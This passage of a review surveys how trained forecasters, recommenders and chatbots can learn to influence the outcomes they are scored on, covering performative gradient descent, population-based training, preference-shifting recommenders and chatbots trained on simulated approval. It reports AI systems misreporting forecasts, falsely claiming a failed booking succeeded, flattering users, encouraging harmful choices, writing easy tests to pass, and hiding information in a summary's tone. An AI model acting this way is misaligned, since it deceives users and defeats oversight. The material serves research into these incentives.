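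### Performative gradient descent

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, built an algorithm that estimates the influence part on purpose. They regard a performatively stable model as a poor result, because the aim of training is a low loss on the data the model actually produces. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start with a few ordinary updates that ignore influence, deploying the model and collecting new data after each.
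2. After every deployment, estimate the quantities that describe the data. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the event's frequency.
3. Divide the recent changes in those quantities by the changes in the model's parameters, which gives an estimate of the response slope.
4. Use the slope to compute the influence part, add it to the ordinary gradient, and update.

Suppose a forecaster in the linear example starts by reporting 0.60, so the event happens 48 per cent of the time. An ordinary update with a step size of 0.1 moves the report to 0.576, and the event then happens 47.04 per cent of the time. The frequency fell by 0.0096 while the report fell by 0.024, so the estimated slope is 0.4. Later updates use this estimate to follow the full gradient of the expected loss, and the report falls past the honest 0.40 to 0.20. Treutlein and Hudson cite the method as one that finds performatively optimal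 reports.

The example assumes the frequencies are measured exactly. With 10,000 outcomes after each report, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard error of about 0.007, so the estimated slope is 0.4 give or take 0.3. Izzo and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the slope that has two parts. The first is the measurement error divided by the step size, so it grows as steps shrink. The second is proportional to the step size and to how sharply f curves, so large steps are also inaccurate. The problem worsens near the optimum, where successive models are nearly the same, and the algorithm has to stop once the gradient is too small to estimate.

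The convergence theorem covers a model with one parameter and normally distributed data whose mean depends on that parameter. It guarantees that the algorithm gets close to a point where the full gradient is zero, provided that the loss is convex when the parameter's effect on the data is included. For a Brier-scored forecast with a linear response f, this condition holds only if the slope of f is at most one half. This excludes f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, for which the loss is concave.

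The experiments used synthetic data with formulas for how people react. In one, a seller sets prices for five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. Ordinary repeated updates, which treat current demand as fixed, settled at prices that brought in less than the maximum revenue. Performative gradient descent followed the same path for its first few updates, then reversed direction and reached the revenue-maximizing prices. In another, spammers alter their emails to get past a filter, and performative gradient descent cut the filter's loss by about 9 per cent compared with ordinary updates.

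The largest gain came from a regression model whose predictions change the numbers it predicts, where the loss fell by more than 90%. The model's influence moved the average outcome but not the random scatter around it, so a fully accurate model would have been both stable and optimal. The stable and optimal models differed because the training objective also penalised large parameters. Accurate forecasts of prices or rainfall totals are likewise optimal under squared error if the forecasts shift the average without changing the spread. This does not hold for probability forecasts, because changing an event's probability also changes its uncertainty.

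The algorithm needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it cannot be applied directly to a language model with billions of parameters. But a forecaster that publishes only a number influences people only through that number. The developer could estimate how the event responds to the number, then use ordinary differentiation to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters. If the forecaster also publishes an argument, it can influence readers in many more ways, and the developer would have to estimate the response to all of them.

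Reactions can also take time. In a follow-up, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) lets the data depend on both the model and the state of the population before the model arrived. Suppose readers who will eventually respond with a slope of 0.4 have made only half of that adjustment when the event resolves. A developer who changes the report once and measures the effect will find a slope of 0.2, and training with that estimate settles at 0.35. The paper's algorithm, Stateful PerfGD, accounts for these delays when estimating the gradient, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

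### Jumps in the response

In the threshold example, f is flat on either side of the jump at 0.60, so a pathwise gradient never includes any influence. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) study this problem in physics, for example when a ball either clears a wall or hits it. They call gradient estimates from derivatives first-order and those from sampled scores, such as policy gradients, zeroth-order.

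Their simplest case is a function that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, with random noise added to the input. Raising the input pushes more samples over the threshold, so the average output rises smoothly and its true slope is positive. But the derivative at every sample is zero, so a first-order estimate is zero however many samples it uses. Because every sample gives the same value, the estimate also appears perfectly precise. A zeroth-order estimate gets the slope right on average.

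The same thing happens to a forecaster that draws its reports from a bell curve centred on 0.30 with a spread of 0.15. A policy gradient moves the centre to about 0.95, while a pathwise gradient through a perfect simulator moves it to about 0.32, where it stays. The few samples above 0.60 pull the centre up slightly because the event is more likely after such reports, but the pathwise update omits the sudden drop in loss at the threshold.

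Replacing the jump with a steep slope makes the first-order estimate correct on average, but not useful. Suppose the chance climbs from 0.30 to 0.95 as the report goes from 0.595 to 0.605, and the bell curve has a spread of 0.10. Only about one sample in 2,300 lands on the slope. The influence part is about −13 for that sample and zero for all the others. A batch of 100 samples will miss the slope 96 per cent of the time, and nothing in the batch will show that anything is missing. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, and found that it affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In their ball-throwing task, first-order updates got stuck on a flat stretch while zeroth-order updates found the best throw.

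Where reactions are gradual near the current report, however, a pathwise gradient is very effective at finding forecasts that lower the loss by changing the outcome. In Hudson's intensive care unit, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90 to 20 per cent. Suppose the doctors apply the 70 per cent rule loosely, along an S-shaped curve, giving extra care to 12 per cent of such patients at a forecast of 60 per cent, half of them at 70 and 88 per cent at 80. Supervised updates then settle at an accurate forecast of about 67 per cent, and 67 patients in 100 die. Pathwise updates settle at 61 per cent, and 80 in 100 die, because a lower forecast leads to less care, which makes death more likely and the outcome easier to predict. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

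Even if reactions to its report were gradual, the threshold forecaster would not move from 0.30 to 0.95, because the loss would still rise on the way there. A pathwise gradient shows which small change in the report lowers the loss, so it removes the need to sample the influential report by chance only when the loss falls along the path to that report.

Suh and colleagues propose mixing the two estimates and relying on sampled scores wherever the estimates disagree too much. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed the bias near jumps. But on simulated walking and hopping robots, they found that noise mattered more than bias, even after they made ground contact 10 to 50 times stiffer. Weighting each estimate by its precision at every time step was enough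 to do well, without a test for jumps. They point out that "unbiased" in this literature means correct for the objective inside the simulator. A forecaster trained on a mistaken model of its readers can therefore learn the wrong report even if its gradients are perfect.

### Long chains of reactions

A pathwise gradient through many steps multiplies together the effect of each step on the next. If every step makes a small change 10% larger, a small change at the start is more than 10¹⁶ times as large after 400 steps. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that the variance of such gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps in chaotic systems, even when the average loss is smooth.

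Differentiating through 400 steps of physics failed to train a simulated four-legged robot, even after an extensive search over training settings. Cutting the 400 steps into shorter pieces, with a stop-gradient between them, worked only for a narrow range of lengths. With very short pieces the robot usually learned to lunge forward a short distance and stay on its feet, and with long ones it learned nothing. PPO, which uses sampled scores, easily outperformed every attempt that differentiated through the physics.

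Chaos is not an obstacle when people read a forecast once before a single event, because they react only once. It could become an obstacle in a simulated market where traders respond to each other over hundreds of rounds. Cutting the gradient chain also determines how far ahead training encourages influence. If a developer simulates a series of daily questions and puts a stop-gradient between days, training can still shift Monday's forecast to make Monday's event more predictable, but not to make Tuesday's event more predictable.

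Metz and colleagues mention learned models as one way around the problem, because a network can replace a long, chaotic calculation with a short, smooth one. They say researchers often differentiate through only a few steps and use a second network to estimate later rewards.

### Agents that train inside a learned model

The Dreamer agents work this way. Each uses its past experience to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen and what reward will follow after each action. It then trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the policy can improve without querying the real environment for every update.

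The original Dreamer (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*) differentiates through its world model, computing the gradient of estimated future reward back through the imagined states to the actions that produced them. On 20 control tasks with camera images as input, it reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best agent without a world model reached 786 after 100 million.

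DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), can combine REINFORCE, which scores sampled actions, with straight-through gradients through the world model, and the weight of each is adjustable. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues used REINFORCE alone for Atari games, where each action is a choice from a short list, because it worked much better. Differentiating through the model worked much better for controlling robots with continuous movements. They suggest that the gradient through the model, which is biased, may learn faster at first, while REINFORCE, which is unbiased, may reach a better solution in the end.

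A forecaster could be trained in either way, and the choice could change what it learns. If it picks from a list of whole percentages, its task resembles choosing actions in Atari games, and sampling inside the model would be the natural method. Simulating outcomes takes little compute, since DreamerV2 simulates 2,500 sequences at once on a single graphics processor. Five such batches would be enough to show that a report of 0.20 scores better than one of 0.40. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), mixes 1 per cent of uniformly random choice into its policy. With 101 possible reports, about 10 of every 2,500 imagined forecasts would then be at 0.60 or above, far more than under a narrow bell curve centred on 0.30.

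But the imagined rewards are only as accurate as the world model. If nobody has ever published a report above 0.60, the model may predict a chance of 0.30 after such a report, and neither kind of gradient will lead to 0.95. Dreamer acts in the real environment between rounds of training and adds what happens to its record. If the model exaggerates the effect of high reports, it will therefore lead the forecaster to publish some, and the results will correct the model. If the model underestimates their effect, the forecaster has no reason to publish them, so the mistake may last.

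Both Dreamer and DreamerV2 keep the world model fixed while they train the policy. This matters for a forecaster because its expected loss depends on the probability its response model gives the event. If the update also adjusted the response model, it could lower the loss by making that model predict that every event is nearly certain, without influencing anyone. A language model that uses the same parameters to forecast and to simulate its readers would need some safeguard against this.

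### Training with a model and searching with one

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls Dreamer's approach background planning. The agent uses its world model during training, and the trained policy acts without imagining possible futures. PlaNet, an earlier agent that Hafner and colleagues compared with Dreamer, plans online, using its model to search for the best sequence of actions each time it acts. A forecaster that compares candidate reports before answering would also be planning online. The table compares the methods, assuming an accurate model of readers' reactions in each case.

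| Use of the model | Linear example | Threshold example, starting near 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise gradient during training | 0.20 | stays near 0.30 |
| Sampling reports inside the model during training | 0.20 | 0.95, if reports of 0.60 or more turn up often enough |
| Comparing all reports when a forecast is made | 0.20 | 0.95 |

If the forecaster searches when it answers, an auditor could observe it comparing possible reports and could stop the comparison by removing the response model. But if training has already built the misreport into the parameters, the network reports 0.20 directly, and removing the response model does not change its report.

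### Simulated readers

The world models in the Dreamer papers predict images and rewards in games and control tasks, and the simulators in Suh's and Metz's experiments predict the motion of objects. None of these models or simulators includes people who read forecasts. Izzo and colleagues do model people who react, but they use simple formulas for demand or for spammers' behaviour.

A developer could simulate readers by prompting language models to play investors, voters or doctors. The forecaster's updates would then include its influence on the event if the simulated readers saw the report before acting, their actions changed the simulated event, and that event determined the score. If the simulated users only asked questions and rated the answers, the forecaster would have no incentive to steer events, although it might learn to say what users like to hear. Simulated readers respond in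 words, which are hard to differentiate through, so the developer would probably train by sampling. Sampling would also capture the effect of sudden jumps in the outcome, which gradients passed through a simulator can miss.

A forecaster that learns to misreport from simulated readers could keep misreporting even if its reports don't influence real readers. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster to report 0.20 against simulated readers who respond as in the linear example, but real readers ignore the report, so the event's chance stays at 0.40. The forecaster's expected loss is then 0.28, compared with 0.24 for an honest report, and if training has stopped, nothing corrects the misreporting. A developer who wants realistic readers without this incentive could keep them in the simulation and train on the simulated outcomes with supervised updates, which settle at a report of 0.40.

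## Selection among models on top of gradient updates

Supervised updates do not account for a forecast's influence on the event it predicts, but developers rarely rely on updates alone. They train several models, or several versions of one, and keep whichever scores best. Scores on live questions reflect any influence the forecasts had on the outcomes, so this selection can favour a model whose forecasts influence events, even if no gradient pushed towards that.

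*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such training as two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts a model's parameters on training examples. The outer loop adjusts hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the step size of each update), and keeps those whose trained models do best on test data. Krueger and colleagues distinguished incentives that are present from those that training reveals. They ran what seem to be the first experiments on whether an outer loop can reveal an incentive that the inner loop hides. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

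Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of inner updates, called the interval, it ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and changes every learner's hyperparameters slightly at random. An ordinary hyperparameter search changes only hyperparameters, but population-based training also copies parameters many times in a run, so it can spread a network that happens to influence its own data. Demski's argument that honest parts of a network crowd out a manipulative part does not apply here, because population-based training copies whole networks.

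### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers and is scored by its squared error on each. Both numbers average zero, so the best pair of predictions is (0, 0). The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

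Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and removes σ² from the expected loss in the next. If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this has an expected loss 0.75 lower in every round after the first. Gradient updates don't account for this gain, because it arrives a round later, and they push the second prediction back towards zero. As expected, learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never settled above 0.5. Learners trained with population-based training often settled above 0.5, although the researchers had used it only to tune the learning rate and had not changed the loss.

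Copying parameters probably matters a great deal in this test. Suppose σ² is 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. At a learning rate of 0.1, noise in the updates pushes the second prediction above 0.5 about one round in fifteen. This lowers the loss on the first number by about 0.07 per round on average, but the noise raises the loss on the second by 0.11. The noise increases total loss at every learning rate, so a search that compared learning rates by long-run loss would not favour noisy learners. But population-based training can copy a learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 when learners are compared, and the copy's prediction then starts above 0.5 too.

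### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is itself one round earlier. The reward in each round depends on its last action and its present one:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
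| Cooperated last round | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round but 1 less in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, and REINFORCE trains it with a discount factor of 0, so each update counts only the current round's reward. The researchers wanted the learner to ignore the future, so they counted defection as passing the test.

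Learners trained by REINFORCE alone nearly always passed. With population-based training they often learned to cooperate, and did so more often with larger populations (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000) or shorter intervals. Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well over the long run, which copying then preserves and spreads. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act.

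The linear example, where a report of p gives the event a chance of 0.24 + 0.4p, shows why the interval matters. Suppose selection copies a forecaster that reports 0.20, and supervised updates with a step size of 0.01 then pull its report back towards the honest 0.40. The report averages about 0.22 after 10 updates and about 0.38 after 200, by which point the updates have undone most of the effect of selection.

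### Two routes to long-run behaviour

The simplest explanation for the failures is that the outer loop measures performance over a longer period than the inner loop. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. Learners then cooperated only when T was above 1. Over T rounds, cooperating throughout instead of defecting throughout loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, because the benefit of cooperating in the last round arrives after the total is taken. The net change in reward is −1/2 for one round, zero for two and +4 for ten.

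This can't fully explain why population-based training failed, because it failed even when it compared learners after every update and used only the latest reward. The researchers suggest that it also exploits a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so has a better reward now. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability c earns (c − 1)/2 on average in any one round, so comparing learners on one round's reward favours cooperation, even though comparing actions within one learner favours defection.

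In the researchers' example, five learners all cooperate and there are no inner updates. One learner switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy scores 1/2 and the original scores −1/2, because only the original defected in the previous round. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy. By the reward table, both defectors then score −1/2 while the cooperators still score 0. The outer loop replaces the defectors one at a time, and within a few rounds all five learners cooperate again.

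To test whether correlation was enough without an outer loop, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning. Their agent gave no weight to future rewards. It chose at random one time in ten and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated reward. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, and to defect after defecting, which earns −1/2.

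In three of five runs with different random seeds, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When it occasionally defected after cooperating, it earned 1/2, which raised its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeded its estimate for cooperating, the agent defected repeatedly, earning −1/2 a round, until the estimate for defecting fell and it went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed close to −0.07, and the pattern persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

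The result is more fragile than the five runs suggest. In a larger set of 30, including those five, only 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. All of them began from a contrived starting point, with an invented memory of a defection that scored −1/2 and a previous action set to cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The runs show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails in practice.

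### The news recommender

The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small network predicts which article the reader will click and puts one at the top of the page. If the reader's type is interested in that article, readers of that type become more likely to return. Showing the article also increases their interest in articles of its type, however interested they were before. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality, and they built it so that every recommender changes its readers. The experiment tests whether an outer loop makes those changes larger.

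One experiment trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the site, and was repeated 20 times with and without population-based training. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones, without changing any hyperparameters. With this selection, the recommenders became accurate faster, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

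A better recommender would change its readers faster even without selection for influence, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Readers changed less with selection than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60 per cent, and more when it was above. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can make use of the incentive. The pattern held if readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests and the audience started out mixed. The researchers suspect that when interests change quickly, a recommender has to relearn its task too often to gain from having changed its readers.

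### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma then loses 1/2, and the next learner to arrive in that copy gains 1. Cooperating improves a rival's standing in the comparison, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation.

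Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every update, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in readers under population-based training, and without population-based training it mostly made learning harder. The researchers attribute this to the sites drifting apart as their readers change, so that a recommender suited to one site does badly on the next.

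For a forecaster, context swapping could only address influence on later questions. In the linear example, a report of 0.20 lowers the expected loss on the event it forecasts, and the forecaster gets that benefit before it moves to another context.

### Few follow-ups

Nobody seems to have published a full replication of these experiments, although Evan Hubinger wrote code to repeat parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by a coauthor of the paper, proposes giving the dilemma to language models to see whether they act for the sake of later rounds. The post reports no results. It notes that the test was designed to evaluate learning algorithms, so it is unclear how a tester should tell a trained model what its goal is. A language model might also cooperate only because it imitates people who plan ahead. A commenter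 suggested using material far from the training text, perhaps an invented language.

Economists and game theorists have since studied Q-learning in the ordinary two-player dilemma. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that a wide class of such learners always settles on either cooperation or defection, depending on the learning rate and the payoffs. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two copies of a Q-learner can end up cooperating if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Neither paper involves an outer loop, but both support the point that a simple learner's behaviour may depend on details of its algorithm that nobody chose with cooperation in mind.

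The closest related experiment with language models is *MONA* (2025), which trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's reward, while MONA credited each step only with its own reward and a judgement of how good the step looked. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was rewarded for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but easy, and programs that exploited them. Models trained with MONA also tried such strategies but did not learn them. They earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

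The researchers did not select among their models. But their results show that a developer who trained one model with MONA and one with ordinary RL, then kept the one with the higher measured reward, would have kept the one that cheated. MONA's short-horizon updates would not have prevented this.

*MONA* also found that short-sighted updates stop working if each step is judged by its consequences. In a loan task, the model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that knowing the nationality improved the decisions. When a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result became the reward for the summary, the model learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone. A forecaster rewarded for how a frozen model of its readers reacted could learn to influence them in the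 same way, even if each update covered only one question.

### Which present practices reward influence

A developer can compare models on questions that had already resolved, on questions where people saw only another model's forecast, or on questions where each model published its own forecast. The table applies these comparisons to the two running examples. In the threshold example, the event's chance is 0.30 if the report is below 0.60 and 0.95 otherwise. The entries are expected Brier losses, so the comparison favours the lower number in each pair.

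| How the developer compares two forecasters | Linear: 0.20 | Linear: 0.40 | Threshold: 0.95 | Threshold: 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On past questions, after reports of 0.40 or 0.30 | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0.633 | 0.210 |
| On live questions where people saw only reports of 0.20 or 0.95 | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.0475 | 0.470 |
| On separate live questions, each publishing its own reports | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.0475 | 0.210 |
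| On the same live questions, where people saw the average report | 0.256 | 0.232 | 0.0475 | 0.470 |

**Hyperparameter search** usually belongs in the top row. Developers choose settings by the loss on held-out questions with known answers, and no choice of settings can change those answers, so the search does not reward influence. It could reward influence if the held-out data came after the forecasts and people had acted on those forecasts. The search can also take too much compute to select strongly. *INFUSER* (2026), which trains one model to generate practice problems for another, considers keeping a change to the generator only if the other model improves on held-out data. The paper rejects this search because each proposed change would need its own reinforcement learning run. It instead estimates the effect of each change from gradients, so an outer loop can be practical even when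 each run takes a lot of compute.

**A/B tests** send some users or questions to one model and the rest to another, as in the third row, and they do reward influence. The gain in the linear example is only 0.008, but a developer who keeps whichever model scores better doesn't need the difference to be statistically significant. With 500 questions per model, the forecaster reporting 0.20 would beat the honest one about 73 per cent of the time. These tests require many separate cases, such as loans, patients or clicks. A national election happens once, and everyone sees every forecast of it, so testers can't give each model its own electorate.

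**Choosing checkpoints by live results** may or may not reward manipulation, depending on whether the candidates' forecasts reach users. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network from some point in its training. If each checkpoint spends a week answering real users, the comparison is like an A/B test, except that a checkpoint also benefits from being deployed in an easy week. Many developers could instead run the candidates in the background, making forecasts that nobody sees while the current model answers users. This method (the second row) favours whichever report best matches the world that the current model has produced, so deploying the best hidden candidate each time has the same effect as repeated refitting. In the linear example, the published report moves from 0.20 to 0.32 and eventually to the honest 0.40, and the live loss rises a little with each replacement.

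That rise matters for **retraining on one's own effects**. Refitting doesn't reward influence, but a team may also have a rule to restore the old model if live results get worse. When a refitted model replaces a report of 0.20 with 0.32, the expected loss rises from 0.232 to about 0.235, so the rule would restore the old model if the team could measure the difference. Detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 52,000 forecasts from each version, so with influence this weak the rule's decisions would mostly be due to chance. With stronger influence, the rule would reliably keep manipulative models.

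**Competition between forecasting services** has different effects depending on whether the competitors answer the same questions. Services that advise different hospitals or lenders are in the third row, because each is scored on outcomes that its own forecasts influence, and customers compare their records. Tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup are closer to the bottom row. Suppose two competitors report 0.20 and 0.40, the public reacts to the average, and the event then has a chance of 0.36. The low report makes the event more predictable for both competitors, but the honest report of 0.40 is closer to 0.36 and has the better expected score.

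A shared contest protects much less against a self-fulfilling forecast. In the threshold example, the average of 0.95 and 0.30 is 0.625, which is enough to bring about the event, and the competitor that reported 0.95 wins by more than 0.42. The rival's forecast of 0.30 would have been just as honest if people had followed it. The rival could avoid losing only by seeing the other forecast before submitting its own, and copying that forecast would add to the forecasts' influence on the event.

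## Experiments in which trained systems could influence what they were scored on

In a few experiments, researchers trained a system on a score it could raise by changing what people choose, want or do, and recorded what it learned. The systems were a forecaster, several recommenders and several chatbots, and most of the experiments used simulated people. Since 2025, companies have also published results from training chatbots on the reactions of real users.

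### A gradient through the decision maker

Hudson proved that competing forecasters have a reason to be honest, and trained small networks to test the idea. Each network receives eight numbers describing a situation and predicts the probabilities of eight outcomes under each of eight actions. A simulated decision maker then picks an action at random, with higher probability for actions whose predicted outcomes it values more. Only the forecast for the chosen action counts towards the loss. The true probabilities come from a fixed, randomly generated network.

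The update differentiates through the decision maker's choice. Suppose, as in the example that Boeken and colleagues adapted, that two actions succeed 50 and 25 per cent of the time, and that the decision maker takes each with a probability proportional to e^(10 × its forecast chance of success). With honest forecasts, the decision maker takes the better action 92 per cent of the time. The worse action is easier to predict, so the expected loss would fall if the decision maker took it more often. At the honest forecasts, the accuracy part of the loss's slope is zero. The influence part, which comes from the forecasts' effect on the choice, is +0.044 for the better action's forecast and −0.044 for the worse action's, so training lowers the better action's forecast and raises the worse action's.

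As the decision maker takes the better action less often, errors in the forecast for that action add less to the expected loss, and the forecast keeps falling. Training ends with a forecast of zero for the better action and 31 per cent for the worse one, and the decision maker takes the better action only 4 per cent of the time. The expected loss falls from 0.245 to 0.204, and the decision maker's success rate falls from 48 to 26 per cent.

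Hudson saw the same self-reinforcing pattern with eight actions. The networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time.

The remedy was competitive scoring, which subtracts a rival's loss from the forecaster's own. In one version, the rival was a copy of the network that made identical forecasts and that the update treated as fixed, so the influence part of the gradient was zero. Another version used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, to produce two slightly different forecasts and scored each against the other. Both versions prevented the manipulation.

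The dropout version also did best at removing the behavior from networks that had already learned it, and its advantage over cutting the gradient through the decision maker's choice was statistically significant. Hudson suspects that when the two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker picks the action it forecasts well, and that this helps training to correct the forecasts for neglected actions. The results held under several variations, including using the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score and pretraining on historical data.

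Optimal-policy analysis predicts this manipulation correctly, because the update follows the full gradient of the expected loss. But Hudson deliberately ran the gradient through the decision maker, as the simplest way to create the problem. The experiment shows that the remedy works and that such a gradient is dangerous. It does not test whether forecasters trained in the usual way, without that gradient, would learn to manipulate.

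### Recommenders that change their users

The recommender studies leave the users' reactions out of the derivative, so influence reaches the update only through sampled rewards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers used PPO to train one recommender on immediate engagement and another on total engagement over time. They then measured how well the recommended items matched the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations:

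| Items judged by | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on total engagement | Total engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Training on total engagement raised engagement by 31 per cent and drove users into one narrow region of preferences, where they consumed items they would not originally have liked. Optimal-policy analysis predicts the direction of this change. The recommender trained on immediate engagement had no reward for long-run influence, but it still pushed users the same way, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

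A recommender can also learn to shift preferences without interacting with any users during training. Carroll and colleagues fitted a model of simulated users to 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, and trained another recommender entirely inside that model. When it served the original simulated users, it reached an engagement of 6.40 but scored −1.24 by their original preferences. The records came from a mixture of earlier recommenders, so they varied enough for the model to learn how recommendations change people. A developer who trained a forecaster against a model of its readers could get the same result.

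Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a less direct strategy. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the rest, so 30 left-wing posts get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75 per cent, showing those ten first and then 20 left-wing posts would get about 16 clicks.

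The recommender learned roughly this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent about a quarter of the session inferring their preferences, then showed mostly right-wing posts for another quarter and mostly left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist user's preferences alone because it could not change them. It also used this strategy with simulated users that were not part of its training.

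This result is better evidence about the incentive than about neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a table of values because it provably converges to the best policy. They avoided a deep network because it might have settled on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one scored better, and they left testing deep networks to future work. The manipulative strategy had only a small advantage over a crude rule that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the best-performing source, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at the manipulative strategy.

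### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by other language models, which rated its replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated replies less likely. Because the users rated the replies after reading them, the ratings included any effect the replies had on the users.

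| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
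| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The advice setting most resembles a forecaster steering an event. The chatbot's words changed what the simulated user did, the user's experience changed later ratings, and training reinforced the words. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly for the user.

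These harmful strategies emerged within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model behaved almost entirely well outside the advice setting and the method explored only by random sampling. Exploration was much easier than it would be for a forecaster that has to discover its influence on elections, because ratings arrived within one or two turns of conversation and the researchers generated 128,000 opening situations across the four settings. They evaluated each model's highest-reward checkpoint, as a developer probably would, so the results partly reflect that selection. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful with this training.

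In the therapy setting, the researchers made some of the users easy to exploit and left the rest as they were. Even when just 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful wishes only from them. This targeting showed little sign of fading as the share of exploitable users fell. Optimal-policy analysis also predicts the targeting, since a chatbot can earn the maximum reward only by treating the two groups differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

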